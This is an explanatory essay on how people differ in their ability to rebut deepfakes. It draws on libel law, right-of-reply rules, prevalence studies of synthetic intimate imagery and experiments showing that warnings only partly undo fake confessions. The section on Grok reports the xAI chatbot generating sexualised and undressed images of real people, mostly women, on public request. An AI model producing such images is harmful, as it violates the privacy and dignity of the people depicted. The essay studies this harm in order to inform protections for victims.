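# Unequal capacity to rebut synthetic media, and who bears the harm of AI misuse

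## What it takes to answer a fabrication

Generative AI, software that produces images, sound, video or text on request, allows almost anyone to make a convincing picture or recording of a real person doing something they never did. Suppose that one such video, made in a few minutes, shows a well-known actor taking a bribe, and that another, made just as quickly, shows a payroll clerk whom perhaps two hundred people know by name. The actor will probably hear of it within hours, because journalists will call for a comment. A publicist will write a denial, newspapers will print it, and a lawyer will send a letter to the website. No journalist will call the clerk, who may learn of the video from a colleague after most of the office has watched it, or may never learn of it and only notice that people have become less friendly.

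The actor and the clerk differ in their *capacity to rebut*, which is a person's practical ability to find a fabrication, show that it is false, reach the people who saw it and get it removed. The actor is a *public figure*, someone with a public role or a large audience, while the clerk is a *private individual*, who has neither.

*Synthetic media* means images, video or audio made or altered with AI. A *deepfake* is a synthetic item that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Usage varies, and the definition in CNTI's primer *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes* also covers realistic depictions of events. *NCII*, or non-consensual intimate imagery, means sexual or nude images created or shared without the consent of the person in them. NCII may be real or fabricated, and "synthetic NCII" is the AI-made kind. A *nudifier* is an app, website or model feature that turns a clothed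 photo of a person into a nude or sexualised one. These tools can be used on anyone with a profile photo, since they need only one picture of a person's face and a few minutes, according to Harlan, Jo and Crockett in *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper on how adults report such images.

### The steps of a rebuttal

To answer a fabrication, a person has to learn that it exists, prove it false, reach the audience that saw it, get the host to act, turn to the law if the host refuses, and bear the burden of doing so. Fame, money, language and age matter differently at each step.

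Before people can answer a fabrication, they have to learn that it exists, and some never do. Harlan and colleagues point out that a victim who does not know about an image cannot make any choice about it. Famous people have fans and reporters who will notice a fake, and rich people can pay a firm to watch for one. Everyone else has to search, but searching for sexual images of oneself can generate engagement signals that push the images higher in search results and recommendations, and an abusive partner with spyware on the victim's phone may see the search. People are also presumably unlikely to find a clip captioned in a language they do not read. A fake of a schoolchild may circulate in a group chat that no adult can see, and the child may be too ashamed to mention it.

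A clerk shown in a fake video can easily say "that is not me", but proving it is harder because the video looks like the clerk. Useful evidence would be the original photograph, a record of being elsewhere, or a forensic analyst's report. Public figures have many diary entries, press pictures and genuine footage that others can compare with a fake, although the footage also helps whoever makes one. Hiring an analyst costs money, and someone who speaks a minority language may struggle to find one who can judge a cloned voice in it. If the fake is a sexual image of a child, the family will have particular difficulty getting it checked, because in many countries it is a crime to pass such images on, even for that purpose.

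Proving that an image is fake also achieves less with synthetic NCII, because viewers who know it is fake have still seen it. Harlan and colleagues follow the law professor Danielle Citron in arguing that real and synthetic images both violate "intimate privacy", the norms that govern access to a person's body and intimate life.

A reply needs to reach the people who saw the fabrication. An actor can reply through newspapers that both followers and detractors read. A clerk cannot find out who watched a clip, because only the platform has that information, and paid advertising or a publicist helps little without it. A reply in one language also does not reach everyone who sees a clip shared in four. A small audience is sometimes easier to reach. A head teacher, for example, can address a whole school in one morning, but the pupil in the picture has little standing to do so and depends on an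 adult to take the matter seriously.

The host of the material, usually a platform, decides whether to remove it. Harlan and colleagues tested the reporting process on seven large services in 2026 and found it cumbersome and opaque. A celebrity's agent may be able to call someone at the company, while a clerk has to fill in a form. Each service has its own categories for the same abuse, and choosing among them is even harder for someone reading the form in a second language. Getting sexual images removed is a little easier when the victim is a child, because sexual images of real children are illegal almost everywhere and the host has less room to dispute a report.

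Victims need the law when the host refuses to remove the material, or when they want compensation or punishment, and this is the stage where money matters most. Many never take legal action, for reasons that Harlan and colleagues say include stigma, self-blame and bad experiences with the police. They also note that the available remedies depend heavily on where the victim lives. A child generally needs an adult to bring a claim, and a victim whose abuser lives abroad may need a lawyer who works in another language. Powerful people can also use the same law against others, and *Cheap Speech and the Gordian Knot of Defamation Reform* warns that they will increasingly use defamation suits to punish critics.

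Answering a fabrication takes money, time and repeated exposure to the image. The person in it must search for it, look at it, record it and report it to each platform, and may have to start again when someone posts a new version. A wealthy victim can hand most of this work to an assistant or a lawyer and avoid seeing the image again. Other victims withdraw. In a 2026 survey by the National Organization for Women, which Harlan and colleagues cite, 32% of the women who reported harassment had tried to delete their personal information from the internet.

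Fame and money help in different ways, so "celebrity" is not a single advantage. Fame helps a person hear about a fabrication and reach an audience with a response. Money helps with proof, lawyers and the work involved. A rich private individual lacks the advantages of fame, and someone who becomes notorious overnight may have public attention but no publicist. The steps in answering a fabrication also depend on one another, so a person who never learns of it cannot benefit from a good complaints procedure or a generous law.

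### The legal root of the idea

American libel law addressed the unequal power to answer a lie long before AI, most explicitly in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). In 1968 a Chicago policeman shot and killed a youth, and he was convicted of murder. The youth's family hired the lawyer Elmer Gertz to sue the policeman. *American Opinion*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, then ran an article that presented the murder trial as part of a Communist campaign against the police. The article called Gertz an architect of the "frame-up" and a "Leninist", and implied that he had a criminal record. None of this was true, and the managing editor had made no effort to check it. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000.

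The trial judge overrode the jury. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official can win a libel case only with clear and convincing proof of "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court had extended that test to public figures in 1967, and the trial judge and the appeal court thought it should cover any discussion of a public issue, whoever the victim was. Gertz could not meet the test because the editor knew nothing about him except what was in the article, and so did not know that the article was false.

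The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, called self-help the first remedy of any victim of defamation, meaning that the victim contradicts the lie to limit the damage. He wrote that public officials and public figures usually have "significantly greater access to the channels of effective communication", so private individuals are more vulnerable and the state has more reason to protect them. Powell gave greater weight to consent. Unlike private individuals, people who seek office or push to the front of a public controversy accept a risk of scrutiny and falsehood.

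The Court therefore let each state choose its own standard for private plaintiffs, so long as the state required some fault by the publisher. In practice that means negligence, a failure to take proper care, which is much easier to prove than actual malice. But a private individual who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost money, and cannot collect punitive damages or damages that a jury presumes.

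*Gertz* gave private individuals a lighter burden than public figures carry, but a heavier one than they used to have. In the older Anglo-American law, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) explains in *Falsehoods and the First Amendment*, they needed to show only falsehood and harm. Sunstein thinks negligence is hard enough to prove that people who spread damaging rumours about ordinary people will seldom be held liable, and adds that most victims of libel do not sue. Even Gertz did not keep the $50,000 at that stage, because the first jury had imposed liability without any finding of fault and the Court ordered a new trial.

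Powell's two reasons fit the payroll clerk better than they fitted Gertz, who had written books and held office in civic groups. The clerk has less access to the press and has chosen even less public exposure. Becoming known only through the fake would probably not make the clerk a public figure, because the Court looked at how far a person had chosen to take part in a controversy and thought truly involuntary public figures "exceedingly rare".

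The remedy fits deepfakes less well, because their makers may be anonymous, whereas Gertz could sue a magazine with a known publisher. A federal statute, section 230, also shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post. Sunstein notes that many courts have applied that shield even to claims that a platform was unreasonably slow to remove a libel. George argues in a law-journal note on deepfake pornography that a photorealistic sexual deepfake qualifies as a defamatory false statement of fact. If courts agree, victims would have a claim but would still need to find someone they could sue.

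### More speech, and a right to reply

Powell did not think that rebuttal usually works. He wrote in a footnote that libel law is rooted in the experience that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie". Advocates of *counterspeech* have far more trust in rebuttal, and believe that the proper remedy for false or harmful speech is further speech. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known statement of this view in a 1927 concurring opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Whitney v. California*. He wrote that where there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". People who quote the phrase tend to drop the condition about time. The case also concerned a woman's conviction for helping to found a Communist party, and Brandeis had political doctrine in mind.

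*United States v. Alvarez* (2012, text on FindLaw) applied the principle to plain lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law against such claims. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Four justices reasoned that true speech is the remedy for false speech, and that it had worked here. People thought Alvarez was a phony even before the FBI began investigating him, the press reported the lie, strangers ridiculed him online, and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

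Alvarez's case is very different from the clerk's. He lied about himself, before a public body, on a point that records could settle. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, thought that an accurate public register of awards might be protection enough. No particular victim had to rebut the lie. The person depicted in a deepfake does have to rebut it, and a payroll clerk has no similar register to show that the depicted events never happened.

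The four justices did not extend their reasoning to defamation, which they treated as a historic exception to free speech. Sunstein finds this awkward, because if counterspeech is an adequate answer to a deliberate lie about a medal, it is hard to see why a deliberate lie about a presidential candidate should lead to damages. One way out, he suggests, is to concede that libel is difficult to answer and often does serious harm. That seems right, especially when the person libeled has no audience.

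Torek (2024), in *Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris, AI Falsehoods and the Limits of Counterspeech*, examined the case most favourable to counterspeech. Donald Trump had shared AI-generated images of Taylor Swift and her fans, with text that falsely claimed her endorsement. Swift, who had 284 million Instagram followers, responded by endorsing his opponent and wrote that the simplest way to combat misinformation is with the truth. Torek, an attorney, accepts that this may work for Swift but doubts that it gives her the redress she deserves, and thinks it unlikely to work for the average person. Franks and Waldman, in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, go further and reject the claim that counterspeech is always the best response as untenable in the digital age. Torek's inference from one extraordinary case is plausible, but it does not establish how often denials fail or whether Swift's reached the people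 who had believed the images.

European governments have tried to use the law to give the injured person an audience. A *right of reply* obliges a newspaper or broadcaster to carry a person's correction of false facts about them. In *Recommendation Rec(2004)16* (2004), the ministers of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights body, advised member states to secure this right, or an equivalent remedy, online and offline. The recommendation updated a 1974 resolution for digital media (McGonagle, 2005, *Committee of Ministers*). Under it, the reply should be published promptly, free of charge and, as far as possible, with the same prominence as the original, so that it reaches the same public with the same impact. The medium should name a contact for requests and link the reply to any archived copy of the original. Anyone refused a reply should be able to go to a tribunal.

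In principle, this removes much of the actor's advantage over the clerk, but it applies only to media with an editor. The ministers defined a medium as one that periodically publishes "edited information", such as a newspaper or a web-based news service. A news site that ran the bribery video would have to give the clerk a reply, but a stranger who uploaded it or forwarded it to a chat group would not. National law may also let a medium refuse a reply in a different language from the original. A reply is also a poor remedy for a fabricated nude, since a prominent denial makes more people aware that the picture exists.

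The Council of Europe's newer *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)4* (2026) deals with platforms directly. In it, ministers expressed strong concern at the "power asymmetry" between platforms and users, acknowledged that women, girls and children face increased risks online, and called on platforms to provide redress. Both recommendations are advice to governments, and a victim cannot enforce either in court.

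### Whom a fabrication hurts

A fabrication can hurt the person depicted, the people it deceives, and the wider public. In *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, Diakopoulos and Johnson considered eight hypothetical deepfakes around the 2020 US presidential election and similarly separated harm to the voters who watch, harm to the candidates who appear, and the threat to the integrity of the election. The public can be harmed even when a fake fools nobody, for instance if guilty people find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings (the "liar's dividend").

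A measure that protects one of these groups may do nothing for another. If a video is prominently labelled "made with AI", viewers who read the label are no longer deceived, and the bribery video loses most of its force. The label hardly helps a woman in a fabricated nude. Sunstein has proposed that the American government may ban a deepfake if it would cause serious embarrassment or reputational harm and nobody has made it obvious, or prominently disclosed, that it is fake. Taken alone, that test would allow a labelled nude. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe a wrong that involves no deception, in which pornographers digitally fuse parts of different women into pliable characters who cannot consent to anything.

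The person depicted is the concern from here on. Voters, viewers and public debate come in where they affect that person.

Anyone deciding where to put protection first needs to know who appears in fabrications and how many of them are private individuals. If most are public figures, the clerk's predicament is real but rare. They also need to know whether a denial repairs the harm even for people who can make themselves heard. If it does not, helping everyone else to be heard is the wrong remedy. Removal is the obvious alternative, but its usefulness depends on whether an ordinary person can find and complete a report, how long platforms take to act, and whether they act sooner for some people than for others. Legislators have begun to set deadlines, in the United States through the Take It Down Act of 2025, so a decision-maker also needs to know what such laws require and whether they have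 changed anything. All of these remedies depend on the victim noticing the fabrication. The remaining questions are which protections work for an unknown person before an image spreads, and whom to protect first when money and attention are limited.

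## Counting who is depicted

Nobody keeps a register of the people depicted in fabricated media, so researchers must estimate their number. They have surveyed the public, counted reports to the authorities, sampled online posts, and searched the web for a fixed list of names. Their results differ widely. In earlier studies of sexual deepfakes, fewer than 5% of targets lacked a public profile, compared with more than half in a 2026 study.

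Some of the gap comes from the unit of counting. Suppose an actress appears in 200 fabricated pictures and a payroll clerk appears in one. A researcher who counts pictures will put the clerk's share at about 0.5%, while one who counts people will find an even split between public figures and private individuals. Both counts are correct, but anyone deciding whom to protect needs the number of people. Most studies count pictures because they are much easier to collect than identities.

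### Asking people

Surveys come closest to a count of people. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. YouGov asked respondents whether, since they turned 18, anyone had taken a nude or sexual picture of them without permission, digitally altered an image to show them that way, stolen such an image, threatened to share one, or shared one. At least one of these had happened to 22.6% of respondents, by their own report.

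The 22.6% figure is not specific to AI, because it includes people whose former partner passed on a genuine photograph. Only 8.0% reported an altered image, which could include a head pasted onto another body with ordinary editing software. When asked specifically about deepfakes, 1.2% of respondents said that someone had made a nude or sexual one of them, which would be 600,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. The figure rises to 2.2% with the addition of people who said that someone had posted such a deepfake or threatened to. These answers are more than three years old and fabrication has become far easier since, so they are more useful as an early baseline than as a current estimate.

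If one respondent in a hundred misread the question or clicked carelessly, most of a 1.2% result would be noise. YouGov screened out bots and people who rushed, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Victims who have never found out will truthfully answer no, which lowers the result.

Survey design also affects the result. Flynn, McCook and their co-authors surveyed 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand and found that 37.7% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse since age 16. The later survey put the Australian figure at 24.5%. The two teams started counting at different ages, which may account for part of the difference, so the lower figure does not show that abuse declined.

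In the ten-country survey, men were more likely than women to report an altered sexual image of themselves (9.4% versus 6.6%), whereas the other evidence, from platform samples and web searches, shows far more women. Some of the men's cases were probably pranks. Among people who reported any of the five kinds of abuse, men more often said that they were fine with it or found it funny, and one described friends in the army having a laugh. Men may also hear about such images more often because the friend who made one shows it to them. Either explanation would mean that surveys undercount women relative to men, but Umbach and colleagues did not test them. They found that women reported more harm.

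For children, the best figures come from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, which surveys them with the police organisation INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT International. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), a statement issued in February, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a report that followed in September, gives a total of just over 1.1 million, probably lower because it has figures for only nine countries. The interviews took place in 2024 and 2025, with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country.

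The share of children who reported an AI-made sexual image of themselves ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia, with an average of 2.0% across the nine countries. The totals estimated from these rates are imprecise because few children in each sample reported such an image. Brazil's rate of 3.0% represents roughly 30 children, and Montenegro's 0.4% about four. UNICEF applied the Brazilian rate to all internet-using Brazilians of that age and estimated 501,666 children, close to half of the nine-country total. If the sample had been a simple random one, chance alone would mean the true Brazilian rate could be anywhere from about 1.9% to 4.1%, or between 320,000 and 680,000 children.

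Careless reporting has already inflated the rate. UNICEF's February statement put it at one child in 25 "in some countries". *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026), a Global Issues news article, gave that as the rate for all 11 countries together. Among the nine countries in the September report, the average is one in 50, and only North Macedonia and the Dominican Republic come near one in 25.

UNICEF acknowledges that children may not know about images of themselves, so the figures may be too low. In principle, dividing the survey figure of 1.1 million by the share of depicted children who know would correct for this. The result would be 2.2 million if half of them know, and about 5.5 million if one in five does. Nobody has measured that share, and a survey of children cannot, because it relies on what they have noticed.

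None of these surveys recorded whether respondents were famous, but the share who were can be roughly estimated. On UNICEF's average, 20 in every 1,000 internet-using children reported a sexual fabrication in a single year. Even on the generous assumption that one child in 1,000 has a public role or a large audience, and that every such child was targeted, at least 19 of the 20 would be private individuals. Victims' accounts of who was responsible also suggest that most victims are not public figures. Across all the kinds of technology-facilitated abuse that UNICEF studied, 57% of cases involved someone the child already knew, and almost half of the adult victims in the ten-country survey blamed a current or former partner.

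### Reports and known incidents

Official statistics record dates, places and case numbers, but they cover a tiny part of the problem. In UNICEF's 21-country data, fewer than 1% of child abuse cases had reached the police, a social worker or a helpline, and in more than 40% the child had told nobody. If deepfake cases follow the same pattern, the true number involving children is more than 100 times the police or helpline count. Adults report more often. In the ten-country survey, 38.8% of victims had gone to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine, while 30.9% had told no one.

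The victims who do report are also unrepresentative. They know about the image, know where to complain and expect someone to listen, so they already have more capacity to rebut than the average victim. A rise in reports may mean more victims, or that a new hotline has become easier to find.

Two American figures on AI-facilitated child abuse do not count victims. According to Global Issues, cases in the United States grew from 4,700 in 2023 to over 67,000 in 2024. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, about users who tried to generate abusive images of children. A user can trigger a report by describing an imaginary child or by uploading a neighbour's school photograph. Several reports may concern one child, and the total can jump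 when one company starts checking users' requests more closely.

Counts of known incidents have the same weakness, but more severely. Medeiros and colleagues also cite a tally of nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where students have used AI tools to make sexual images of classmates since 2023. The tally includes at least 600 identified victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case. UNICEF's estimate for nine countries in a single year is well over a thousand times larger, a gap too large to be explained by differences in the periods and countries covered. Most of the children in the survey estimate were never part of an incident that a school, a court or a newspaper dealt with.

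Lists compiled from news coverage lean further towards the famous, because editors choose stories about people readers will recognise. The fabricated sexual images of Taylor Swift in January 2024 drew worldwide attention. A schoolgirl's case may make the local paper if her parents complain publicly, which many families will not do. News lists are useful for learning what kinds of fabrication exist, but close to useless for estimating what share of victims are private individuals.

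### Sampling what people post

The most direct evidence about what fakes people make comes from the places where they post them. For years the main one was MrDeepFakes, a website that accepted only fakes of celebrities and closed in May 2025. A researcher who sampled it, however carefully, would learn almost nothing about private individuals.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a site without that rule, the anonymous message forum 4chan. On its Adult Requests board, people posted a photograph of someone and asked strangers for a nude or sexual version. The researchers collected 3,661 threads from late January to early March 2026. They used software to identify sexual images that AI had made or altered, and treated all 8,203 videos as synthetic after checking a sample of 200. This gave 24,105 items of synthetic NCII. People who were not celebrities appeared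 in 55.8% of the items and in 60.3% of the videos. The researchers note that the figure in earlier studies was 4.7%.

The increase from 4.7% to 55.8% does not establish that targets shifted from celebrities to ordinary people, as Cui and colleagues suggest, because the first figure comes from a site that banned private targets and the second from a board that invited them. That difference would raise the private share even if nothing had changed over time. Some real shift is still plausible, because building a custom model of one person used to require about 20 clear photographs, which celebrities have and ordinary people may not, whereas current tools need only one. The 4chan data are consistent with this explanation. SDXL, an image model for which hobbyists share many add-on files trained on particular celebrities, produced 36.4% of the fully synthetic pictures of celebrities and 18.2%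 of those of other targets. Measuring the shift properly would require counting targets on the same site before and after the tools changed.

Requests on the board for fakes of people who were not celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one. The board may well also exaggerate the share of fakes that depict private people, because fakes of film stars are easy to find without asking, while a fake of a former classmate has to be made to order.

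The line between famous and unknown is uncertain. Cui and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to classify each target as a celebrity or not, with a second check to catch ordinary people mistaken for celebrities. The classification was right for 88 of 100 test images. If every error ran in one direction, the true private share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. They also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. A hairdresser with 12,000 followers would meet that threshold, but would have a capacity to rebut much closer to the clerk's than to the actor's.

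Counting tools on the same website leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Cui and colleagues found that 98.6% of 864 sexual add-on files, each trained on a particular person, were for female celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues, studying a different part of 4chan from June to November 2025, found 156 such files for 141 female celebrities. People share files that others will want to use, and few strangers want a model of someone they have never heard of. The files are therefore a misleading measure of who is depicted, because they are almost all for celebrities, while most of the finished images on the Adult Requests board showed other people.

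Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, answers many requests in public, which allows a different kind of sample. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used ten accounts to check Grok's latest replies at random moments between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They gathered about two million conversations and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image that they could still retrieve. A model that reads both text and pictures flagged 2,643 of these. One researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526 as synthetic NCII, or 3.05% of those analysed. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving those out gives 2.94%.

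That rate covers public posts after X restricted Grok's image tools in January, following a wave of sexualised pictures the previous winter. The definition also covered more than nudity. More than half of the confirmed cases involved a request to put someone in a sexualised outfit, and 42.2% involved a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body. The count therefore includes images such as a politician in a bunny costume as well as a woman whom a user has undressed.

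Of the 1,822 entries for people in these images, 25.1% were content creators, 23.9% celebrities, 22.7% private individuals and 5.3% politicians. The rest were adult performers or "other". Women, or people who looked feminine, accounted for 80.9%. The model's gender labels matched human judgement 99.5% of the time, so that breakdown is reliable. The breakdown by public role is unreliable, because the model's labels were right for only 52% of the 200 entries that two people checked, and the checkers often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual or a content creator.

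Fontana and colleagues regard 22.7% as a conservative estimate of the private share, because some people in the other categories may have been private individuals. The estimate could also be too high, because the model may mistake content creators it does not recognise for private individuals. If everyone in the "content creator" and "other" groups were private, the private share would be about 65%. The study shows that private individuals are a substantial group among the targets, but not whether they are a quarter or a half.

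The Grok figures have two further limits. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so their preferences partly determine the mix of targets. The sample also contains only requests that users were willing to make in public. This probably skews it towards celebrities, because someone who wants to undress a colleague in an image has good reason to do it elsewhere.

None of these methods capture what people do in private chats. Cui and colleagues found invitations on 4chan to Discord and Telegram groups, and links to file-hosting services where people could download finished images. A young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF's interviewers that she opened a message from a fake Instagram profile and found an image of her own head on someone else's body. A sample of public posts would not include that picture, and UNICEF learned of it only because she knew about it and agreed to talk.

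### Searching for a fixed list of names

Another method is to search for every name on a complete list of a group's members, which shows what fraction of the group is affected. Shultz (2026) did this in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a study for the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation. In July 2026 he searched for 5,872 members of the national parliaments of all 27 European Union countries on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. He found 138 women and nine men who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After he adjusted for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law, the odds for women were 33 times those for men. Female ministers and party leaders faced more exposure than other women in parliament.

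To check the method, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Seven matched the names of real adult performers and the rest returned nothing, so the results for politicians are unlikely to be random.

A second Agora study shows how many different things "associated with" can mean. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites in late September 2026. They found 50 affected members, 46 of them women, or roughly one in six of the Parliament's women. The study sorted the findings into categories, and one person can fall into several. Manipulated sexual images were online for eight members, all women. For 22 members, there were "gateway" pages, which place a politician's biography, social media accounts or official portrait beside a link to a nudifier. Eleven had some other live page or request under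 their name. For 37, a search result remained but no longer led to anything. The researchers allow that in some of these cases there may never have been an image, since websites misuse politicians' names to attract search traffic. For 26, the result pointed to a website that the authorities had seized.

The share of women in the European Parliament associated with deepfake porn falls from one in six to about one in 35 if only images that were online are counted. The higher figure is also useful, because a gateway page lets anyone produce a fake in a few clicks and an old search result can embarrass a politician after the images are gone, but neither is a fabrication that somebody has seen. News reports that turn "associated with" into "victims of deepfake porn" therefore overstate what the researchers found. The same caution applies to the figure of 138 women in national parliaments, because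 that study also included gateway pages and leftover search results.

Unlike any platform sample, the audits start from a known number of people. Shultz can say that women are at greater risk than men because he knows how many of each he searched for. The weakness is that everyone on the list is a public figure. The same search would not work for payroll clerks, because people who post fakes of them will often leave out their full names, and a common name would bring up strangers. The search also covers only websites that Google's tools index, so it would miss a picture that circulated in a closed group of party colleagues.

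### One message board, several answers

The 4chan data show how much the private share can change when only the counting rule changes. Of Cui and colleagues' 24,105 items, about 10,660 show celebrities and about 13,450 show other people, so the private share by item is 55.8%.

To count people, one has to know how often each person appears. The researchers identified 2,700 different celebrities, who appear in just under four items each on average. They did not count the other targets, but say that each appeared in only a small number of items. If the average was three, there were about 4,480 private individuals, or 62% of everyone depicted. If it was two, there were about 6,720 (71%), and if each appeared only once, there were 13,450 (83%). Counting people instead of images would therefore very probably give a higher private share than the published 55.8%.

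The table shows these results alongside those from other sources. The entries for people on 4chan and for children are estimates from the arithmetic above, and the others come from the studies.

| Source | What was counted | Private share | Main reason it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on model files on 4chan (Cui and colleagues) | Files trained on one person | Under 2% | People share files of celebrities, whom others recognise |
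| Earlier studies that Cui and colleagues cite | Targets of sexual deepfakes | 4.7% | A leading site admitted only celebrities |
| Public Grok posts (Fontana and colleagues) | People in confirmed images | 22.7% | Labels for public role were right about half the time |
| 4chan images and videos (Cui and colleagues) | Items | 55.8% | Celebrities appear many times each |
| 4chan images and videos, converted to people | People | 62% to 83% | Depends on how often each private target appears |
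| 4chan requests (Cui and colleagues) | Requests | Nearly 75% | Users ask for what they cannot find elsewhere |
| Household survey of children (UNICEF) | Children who know of an image | 95% or more | Leaves out children who do not know |

The sources near the top of the table record what people want to publish or share widely, while those near the bottom come closer to measuring who has been harmed. The lower rows therefore deserve more weight in decisions about whom to protect. They suggest that most people depicted in synthetic NCII are private individuals, probably by a wide margin.

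A celebrity's risk is still substantial. The ten most targeted celebrities on the 4chan board accounted for 15.7% of all celebrity items, or about 170 items each in six weeks. One celebrity appeared in 38 threads, whereas a fake of a private person rarely left the thread where it began. A famous woman is more likely than a private person to be targeted and will face far more copies, but there are many more private people. If a service helped individuals in proportion to the volume of abuse, most of its money would go to the famous, while a service open to every victim would spend most of its money on private people.

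### Fabrications that are not sexual

None of these counts would include the bribery video of the payroll clerk. UNICEF's question about AI was about sexual images, and so was every item about altered images in the ten-country survey. The Agora researchers searched websites known for pornography and for leaked or covert pictures. Fontana and colleagues did not classify the roughly 48,500 Grok conversations that remained after they removed the synthetic NCII, though some of those conversations must have contained non-sexual fabrications of real people.

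The remaining evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the false images of Taylor Swift's political endorsement, and these cases become public mainly when someone famous is involved. They are not enough to estimate how many people cloned voices or fake confessions have harmed, or what share were private individuals.

The shares found for sexual material also can't safely be applied to other kinds of fakes. Someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate needs only a photograph and a motive, and the picture serves its purpose even if nobody else ever sees it. A fake bribery video works only if the viewers know who the person is. The targets of fakes aimed at the general public are therefore probably more often politicians and celebrities. A fake aimed at an office, a school or a family has a small audience that knows the victim well, so its target is almost certain to be a private individual.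 The clerk could lose a job over a fake of this second kind without it leaving a trace that any of the researchers above would have found.

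## Whether a denial repairs the harm

Suppose the payroll clerk is lucky enough to hear about the bribery video from a colleague on the day it appears. The clerk immediately says it is fake, and everybody in the office hears the denial. Fame and money matter less here, because the denial has already reached the people who saw the video. It is still uncertain whether they will treat the clerk as they did before.

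### What a denial can achieve at best

A faked confession or racist recording harms the person it depicts because people believe it. If a denial convinced everyone, most of the harm would stop, but colleagues could not take back what they had already said, and an employer might not reverse a dismissal.

A denial of a sexual fabrication cannot undo the viewing, but it corrects the idea that the person posed for the picture, which may matter a great deal if a parent or employer would punish them for posing. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) counts generating the image as an infringement of sexual privacy even if nobody shares it, so this harm comes before the viewing.

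Extortion works before any image is released, when the victim has nothing yet to deny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cases in which someone fabricates intimate images of a person and threatens to release them unless the person pays. Eaton (2025) counts such a threat as a form of image-based sexual abuse in its own right. The victim could in principle weaken the threat by announcing that any such image is fake, but that would mean telling family and colleagues about the images the victim would pay to keep from them.

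A single fabrication can cause several of these harms at once. A fake nude of a teacher may embarrass her, make some parents think she sells such pictures, and give its maker something to threaten her with. A denial can help correct the parents' mistake but can do little about the embarrassment or the threat.

### Experiments with fake confessions

A denial ought to work best against a fake confession, and psychologists have tested something close to this case. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. They filmed one actor and swapped in another's face to make a deepfake. They also made a control version of the original footage in which the noise of a slot machine drowns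 out the incriminating words. After watching the one-minute video, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

In the first experiment, 75 Americans saw the deepfake after a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and 100 saw the control version with no warning. The warning did not fully cancel the effect of the confession. The warned group's ratings averaged 0.87 and the control group's −0.40, a difference of almost one standard deviation (d = 0.96), which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

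Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this. Of the 75 people in the warned group, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. More than half of the 52 judged Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

A second experiment, with 275 Americans, added a generic warning that deepfakes exist, groups that saw the deepfake without a warning, and groups that saw an unaltered recording of an actor. The third, with 223 people in the United Kingdom, used a different story, in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

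| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Unaltered recording of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Control, with the confession drowned out | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Unaltered recording of the influencer | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

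In the second experiment, the specific warning lowered the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.62, compared with −0.29 for the control. It therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect on the ratings, or about 52% when measured by counting the people in the table instead. The clerk would be much better off with such a warning, but would still face many colleagues who held the fake confession against them.

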